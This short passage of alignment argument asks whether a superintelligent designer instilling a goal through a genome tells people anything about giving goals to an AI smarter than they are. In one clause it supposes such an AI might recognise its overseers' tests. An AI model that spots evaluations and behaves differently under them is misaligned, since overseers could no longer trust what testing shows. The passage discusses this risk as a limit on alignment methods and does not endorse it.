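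If the superintelligent designer made people value fitness for its own sake, that would show that a designer who completely understands a mind can give it a chosen goal. It wouldn't follow that people can do the same with an AI more intelligent than they are, because they couldn't predict its inventions or be sure it hadn't recognised their tests. If the designer failed, that might be because a genome shapes a brain too indirectly, and people who train an AI don't have to work through a genome.
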